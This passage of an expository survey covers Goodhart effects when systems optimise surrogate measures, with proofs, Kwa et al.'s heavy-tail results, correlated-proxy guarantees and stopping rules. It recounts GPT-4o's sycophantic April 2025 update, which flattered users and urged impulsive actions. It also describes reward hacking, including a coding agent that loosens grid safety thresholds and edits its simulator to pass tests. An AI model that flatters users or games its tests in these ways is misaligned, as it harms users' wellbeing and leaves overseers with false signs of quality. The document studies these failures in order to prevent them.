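for $K$ actions, $N$ policies, $T$ rounds and $B$ measurements, apart from logarithmic factors. Measuring 3% of outcomes makes the last factor 6.8, compared with 2 for measuring all of them, so the guarantee weakens about 3.4 times while the cost of measurement falls 33 times. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the $\sqrt{T/B}$ in the worst case.

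In simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 measurements, the algorithm did substantially better than versions that used only one of the two considerations. It was also tested on KuaiRec, a record of real people watching short videos. The surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome was how much of the video they watched. Adjusting the probability after seeing the surrogate helped most when the budget covered 4% to 8% of outcomes. With a smaller budget, the algorithm used most of its measurements while getting started, and with a larger one, both versions had plenty. In some settings, the final policies performed nearly equally well, even though the algorithm had lost less along the way.

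The outcome in this test is known within minutes, much sooner than yearly retention would be. The theory also assumes that outcomes arrive quickly, because the algorithm uses each measured outcome before the next round. The algorithm is meant for outcomes that are expensive to measure, and a company whose outcomes also arrive months late would have to combine it with a method like Spotify's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

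OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows a risk of relying on short-term approval from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

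The reason was sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

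A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The ranking switches at 40%, even though the scores from each signal stay the same. OpenAI's reports don't give the real weights.

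Results from the checks before release were mostly positive. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide the release measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so they partly repeated the measure that training had just raised. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

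OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Delay seems to be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, and a test for sycophancy could probably have found it before release. Measuring long-term satisfaction might also miss the problem, since some people may happily use a flattering chatbot for years. Neither report addresses whether the update would have raised or lowered retention, so this isn't a demonstrated surrogate paradox, unlike the notifications case.

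In its fuller report, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments in May 2025, and the report isn't evidence of how well the company kept them.

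People outside OpenAI could see how the model behaved. A post on the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called users brilliant and even divine, and that users had no way to learn what had changed from day to day. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second as a much deeper explanation, like a good report on a service failure.

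The explanation of the cause relies on OpenAI's own account. The company wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and it didn't publish the reward weights, the evaluation results or the A/B data. Some later accounts were more definite. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, an explanation that leaves out the changes to memory and data. Only OpenAI could measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, by training the model again without it and comparing the two versions.

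## How an estimate's error limits the gain from optimising it

Users' thumbs ratings may have helped to make GPT-4o worse, although OpenAI considered them a useful signal. Optimising a surrogate can produce a bad result even if the surrogate is accurate for nearly everything a system does, because optimisation favours the options that the surrogate overrates. The damage depends on the size of the largest errors and on whether the overrated options are also worse than the rest.

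### When even the largest error is small

Write $q(a)$ for the true quality of option $a$ and $\hat q(a)$ for its estimate, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $a^\star$ be the truly best option and $\hat a$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
q(\hat a)&\ge \hat q(\hat a)-\varepsilon\\
&\ge \hat q(a^\star)-\varepsilon\\
&\ge q(a^\star)-2\varepsilon.
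\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the limit on the error, and the second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. If scores out of 100 are never off by more than 3 points, picking the option with the top score loses at most 6 points compared with picking the best option. The loss can be that large when the best option scores 3 points too low and a rival scores 3 points too high. This maximum loss is the same however many options there are and however hard a program searches.

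Few surrogates have a limit on their error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that earlier theory often assumed such a limit, but that in many realistic cases a surrogate's error can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose an estimate is exactly right for all but one of a million programs. The remaining program is worth 0 but has an estimated value of 100, and the best program is worth 10. The average error is only 0.0001, but choosing the program with the highest estimate yields 0 instead of 10.

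The same thing happens more gradually when a policy shifts towards high scores. Let $L(a)$ be the new policy's probability of an option divided by the original policy's. The average error then rises by exactly the covariance between $L$ and the error, measured over the original policy's options. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the rise is at most

$$e\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

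where $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the variance of $L$. For best-of-N, $\chi^2=(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. The average error of the winner can therefore be as high as $7.0e$ with 100 candidates and $707e$ with a million.

These are worst cases. In the first section's example, where quality and error were both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the candidate with the highest estimate out of 100 had an average error of only 1.77. Between these extremes, the outcome depends largely on how common very large errors are.

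### From 100 candidates to a million

With a million candidates and normally distributed errors, the best candidate has an average quality of 4.86, while the highest-scoring one averages 3.44. The highest-scoring candidate's score overstates its quality by 3.44 on average, but adding candidates still raises the average quality of the one selected.

Now replace the normal errors with ones that have the density $2/\big(\pi(1+x^2)^2\big)$. They also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but very large errors are much more common. The winner's average quality changes as follows:

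| Candidates | No errors | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

If a winner has score $S$ and quality $v$, its error is $S-v$. With normal errors, the most likely value of $v$ is half the score, as the shrinkage factor in the first section implies. With the heavy-tailed errors, the most likely $v$ minimises $v^2/2+2\log(1+(S-v)^2)$, which gives $v\approx4/S$ for large $S$. The top score among a million candidates with these errors is typically about 67, so nearly all of it is error and the winner is hardly better than a random candidate.

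Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both of their results assume that the error is independent of quality. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a tail that is regular enough and much heavier than that of quality, the average quality of options scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal errors, the average quality above the threshold rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

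Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Suppose a policy's scores have the heavy-tailed density above, and training raises the probability of a score over 1,000 from about 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000. The average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.014 nats. With normally distributed scores, the same rise would take at least 1.1 nats. At 0.014 nats, normally distributed quality can rise by at most 0.17 standard deviations, according to the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from the section on reward models. A policy can therefore get a high score while staying close to the original and hardly improving in quality.

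Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. One reward model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best they found were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, but they couldn't search all possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, though it can distort a task such as trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

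### When quality falls below its starting point

Heavy-tailed errors alone can eliminate the whole gain from selection, but they can't make the selected candidate worse on average than a random one. If errors are independent of quality, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, so selecting by score can't lower average quality.

The average quality changes by the covariance between $L$ and $q$ over the original policy's options, so it falls exactly when the new policy tends to favour options of below-average quality. This requires overrated options to be worse than typical ones. For example, an agent with limited time may spend it tricking a test instead of making the repair, so the most overrated attempts are also the poorest repairs.

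If quality and score are jointly normal, average quality is a straight-line function of the score, so it either rises all the way or falls from the start. It can rise and then fall only if very high scores relate to quality differently from ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, since a policy that selects for large errors in the score may produce features that people dislike.

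Selecting for higher scores can also stop improving average quality when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 if quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from candidates with quality between −1 and 1. Average quality at extreme scores should tend to 1, because a candidate with quality near 1 needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues say that it tends to 0. With either limit, average quality stops rising, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep rising.

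### How bias and noise add up over many experiments

When a company tests thousands of small changes, a bias in its estimates can repeatedly push the system in the same wrong direction. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (Ting and Hung, 2025) models this with a single adjustable setting $x$. The outcome is best at $x=0$ and is lower by $\tfrac12rx^2$ elsewhere, where $r$ sets how steeply it falls. Each experiment proposes moving $x$ one step up or down, and the company makes the change if the measured effect is statistically significant. The setting drifts towards $x=0$ but keeps fluctuating around it, because noise lets some bad changes through.

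Suppose a surrogate is best at $x=\mu$ instead of 0, but has a signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$ times as high as the outcome's. When effects are small compared with the noise, the average long-run loss is

$$\frac r2\left(\mu^2+\frac{\alpha}{2\gamma\theta}\right),\qquad \theta=\frac{r\,\phi(c)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of an experiment on the outcome, $c$ is the significance threshold, $\alpha$ is the chance that a change with no effect passes it, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Doubling the bias $\mu$ quadruples its part of the loss, while doubling the noise only doubles the other part. The surrogate gives a better final result than the outcome itself if

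$$\mu^2<\frac{\alpha}{2\theta}\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right).$$

A surrogate's precision helps while the system is far from its best setting, but near that setting the surrogate's bias adds more loss than its precision removes. In an invented example with $r=0.001$, $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the system starts at $x=100$, where the loss is 5. The surrogate has four times the outcome's signal-to-noise ratio, but its optimum is at $\mu=15$. After about 6,700 experiments, the expected loss is 1.34 if the company measures the outcome and 0.24 if it uses the surrogate. In the long run, the loss is 0.12 with the outcome and 0.14 with the surrogate.

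A strict significance threshold, by contrast, slows progress but lowers the final loss. In this model, accepting 40% of useless changes instead of 5% speeds up progress almost fourfold but roughly doubles the final loss. Ting and Hung don't say how a company should measure the bias in practice. Their model also keeps $\mu$ fixed, so it doesn't cover a surrogate that gets worse as teams learn to exploit it.

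### Why an improving system can turn the wrong way

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain overoptimisation with geometry. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. This makes each policy a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in that space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies along that direction.

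Suppose a delivery agent can vary its speed $x$ and its care $y$. Customers value $x+2y$, but the company measures only $x$. The agent starts at $(0,0)$ and can't go beyond the line $x+y=1$, where any increase in speed requires an equal decrease in care.

| Position | Surrogate, $x$ | Outcome, $x+2y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Moves along the limit to (3, −2) | 3 | −1 |

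At first the agent can go faster without being less careful, so both the surrogate and the outcome improve. When it reaches the limit of how fast it can go carefully, the fastest way to raise the surrogate is to work faster but less carefully, which lowers the outcome.

The account also gives a stopping rule. Suppose a developer knows that the directions of surrogate and outcome differ by at most an angle $\theta$ (unrelated to the $\theta$ above). If the policy moves at an angle $\psi$ to the surrogate's direction, its angle to the outcome's direction is at most $\psi+\theta$. The outcome can't fall while this sum is at most 90°, or equivalently while $\cos\psi\ge\sin\theta$. The developer should stop when the surrogate's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible gain. In the delivery example, $\theta$ is 63° and $\sin\theta$ is 0.89. The gain is 1 before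 the limit and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the agent at $(1,0)$, just before the outcome starts to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the outcome rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any outcome within the angle could get worse, even if the actual outcome would have kept improving. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

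The main practical difficulty is knowing the angle $\theta$. If the developer's figure is too low, the rule may give no protection. True results could help to estimate $\theta$, but the developer lacks them. The method also requires knowing how often a policy reaches each situation, which is hard to estimate for a language model because it almost never produces the same long text twice.

### What a correlation with the outcome guarantees

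Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation $r$ between surrogate and outcome under an existing policy, which is easier to measure. In their traffic example, average speed is a good surrogate for short journey times as long as cars drive roughly as humans do. They call it reward hacking when optimising a correlated surrogate produces a policy with a worse outcome than the existing one.

The correlation alone gives a guarantee. Measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages under the existing policy. The outcome then equals $r$ times the surrogate plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the surrogate. Suppose the new policy raises the surrogate by $G$. By the covariance limit above, the remainder can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Part of the change in the policy went into raising the surrogate, and allowing for that gives a tighter limit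 on the change in the outcome:

$$\text{change in outcome}\;\ge\; rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove this inequality in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and train policies to maximise its right side. Laidlaw and colleagues' method subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the surrogate, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. Both methods compare how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there, because a small change in steering can put a car in a new situation.

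The guaranteed gain can be far below the actual gain. In the example with normal errors, where $r=0.71$, the guaranteed gain for best-of-N peaks at 0.39 with three candidates and disappears above 12, while the actual gain keeps growing, to 1.77 with 100 candidates and 3.44 with a million. A developer can't tell from the correlation whether the errors are normal, so the guarantee has to cover much worse errors too.

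In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty led to better outcomes than penalising only differences in actions from the existing policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. But neither guarantee covers a policy that does something the existing policy never does, because there are no data on the outcome. Serious flaws in the estimate are also most likely to affect a new policy in these cases.

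### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed objective must convey about what its designer wants before a very capable system can safely maximise it. In their example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests.

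Their simplest case assumes that each possible outcome is safe with a small probability $s$, independently of the others, and attainable with a small probability $p$. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. One can picture the outcomes sorted at random into $1/p$ groups, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. The objective must therefore rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. If the system is to reach a safe outcome with probability $V$, the objective must contain at least

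$$\frac1p\left[V\log_2\frac Vs+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-s}\right]$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. With $s=0.1\%$ and $V=90\%$, the bracket is 8.5 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the total is 8.5 million bits, and a comparison between two outcomes provides at most one.

The danger comes from a further assumption, that aimless behaviour is fairly safe but skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal is not. For example, an untrained robot falls over, while a highly capable one with a random goal might rearrange everything around it. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues does not include this danger, because an answer chosen without information about rewards is on average no worse than one from the original policy. In both models, limited information about the outcome limits what optimisation can achieve, but going too far can do harm in the first and only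 wastes effort in the second.

The number of bits depends heavily on treating outcomes as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good, and argue that the number stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If they were attainable independently, a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the factor $1/p$ would fall from a million to 1.6. Real outcomes presumably lie somewhere between these two cases.

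The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, that the objective depends only on results and not on actions, and that the system maximises it perfectly. It doesn't cover models that stop learning before release, as most current ones do, or objectives that people keep correcting. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an objective with very little information can improve on aimless behaviour if the system optimises it only weakly. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable strength of optimisation exists but gives no way to find it without true results.

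### How the seven cases differ

| Case | Wait for the true result | Form of signal | Surrogate | Main error | Remedy that has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marks | Minutes | One mark per answer | Almost none | Noise, and groups with identical marks | Compare answers to the same question; choose tasks of middling difficulty |
| Error messages and critiques | Minutes | A score and text | The model's reading of the text | Wrong or unusable advice | Let the true score accept or reject changes |
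| Credit within an episode | A whole agent run | One result for many decisions | Estimated credit for each turn | Noise, and false matches between situations | Combine credit for turns with the final result |
| Reward models | As long as people take to judge | Choices between answers | Predicted preference | Overrated unfamiliar answers | Stop early; collect fresh comparisons |
| Imperfect tests | An expert's review | Pass or fail | The test suite | False positives | Improve the tests; limit attempts |
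| Training recipes | A full training run | Loss or benchmark scores | Smaller or shorter runs | Changes in ranking with scale or time | Adjust learning rates; keep more candidates |
| Recommenders and chatbots | Months or years | Differences between user groups | Early behaviour | Effects that early behaviour misses | Run some long tests; update forecasts |

In the first three cases, the true result can still correct the training, except when a method follows the model's reading of a critique without checking the score. Such a method has the same weakness as a reward model.

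The other four differ most in how widely the optimiser can search. A developer comparing 25 collections of text has only 25 estimates that could be wrong, and nobody chose the collections to exploit a small model's weaknesses. A small model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly is therefore quite useful. A reward model with the same accuracy is much less safe to optimise, because a policy can choose among an enormous number of answers and training moves it towards the overrated ones. Product teams fall in between, since people propose the changes but can learn which ones raise an early measure.

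Searching longer can make the result worse when the score is graded, but false positives in a pass-or-fail test only limit accuracy, unless the model learns to exploit them. Early user behaviour can mislead even after a single change made without any search, as in the surrogate paradox.

Developers can correct a surrogate while optimisation continues if true results arrive quickly. They can collect new comparisons after every batch of answers, but a company can't learn this year's annual retention in time to choose next week's update. Developers can also tolerate more error in an estimate when the remaining gains are large. A fairly biased comparison would still show a twofold improvement in a training recipe, but it could easily hide the small savings that new optimisers offer in larger models.
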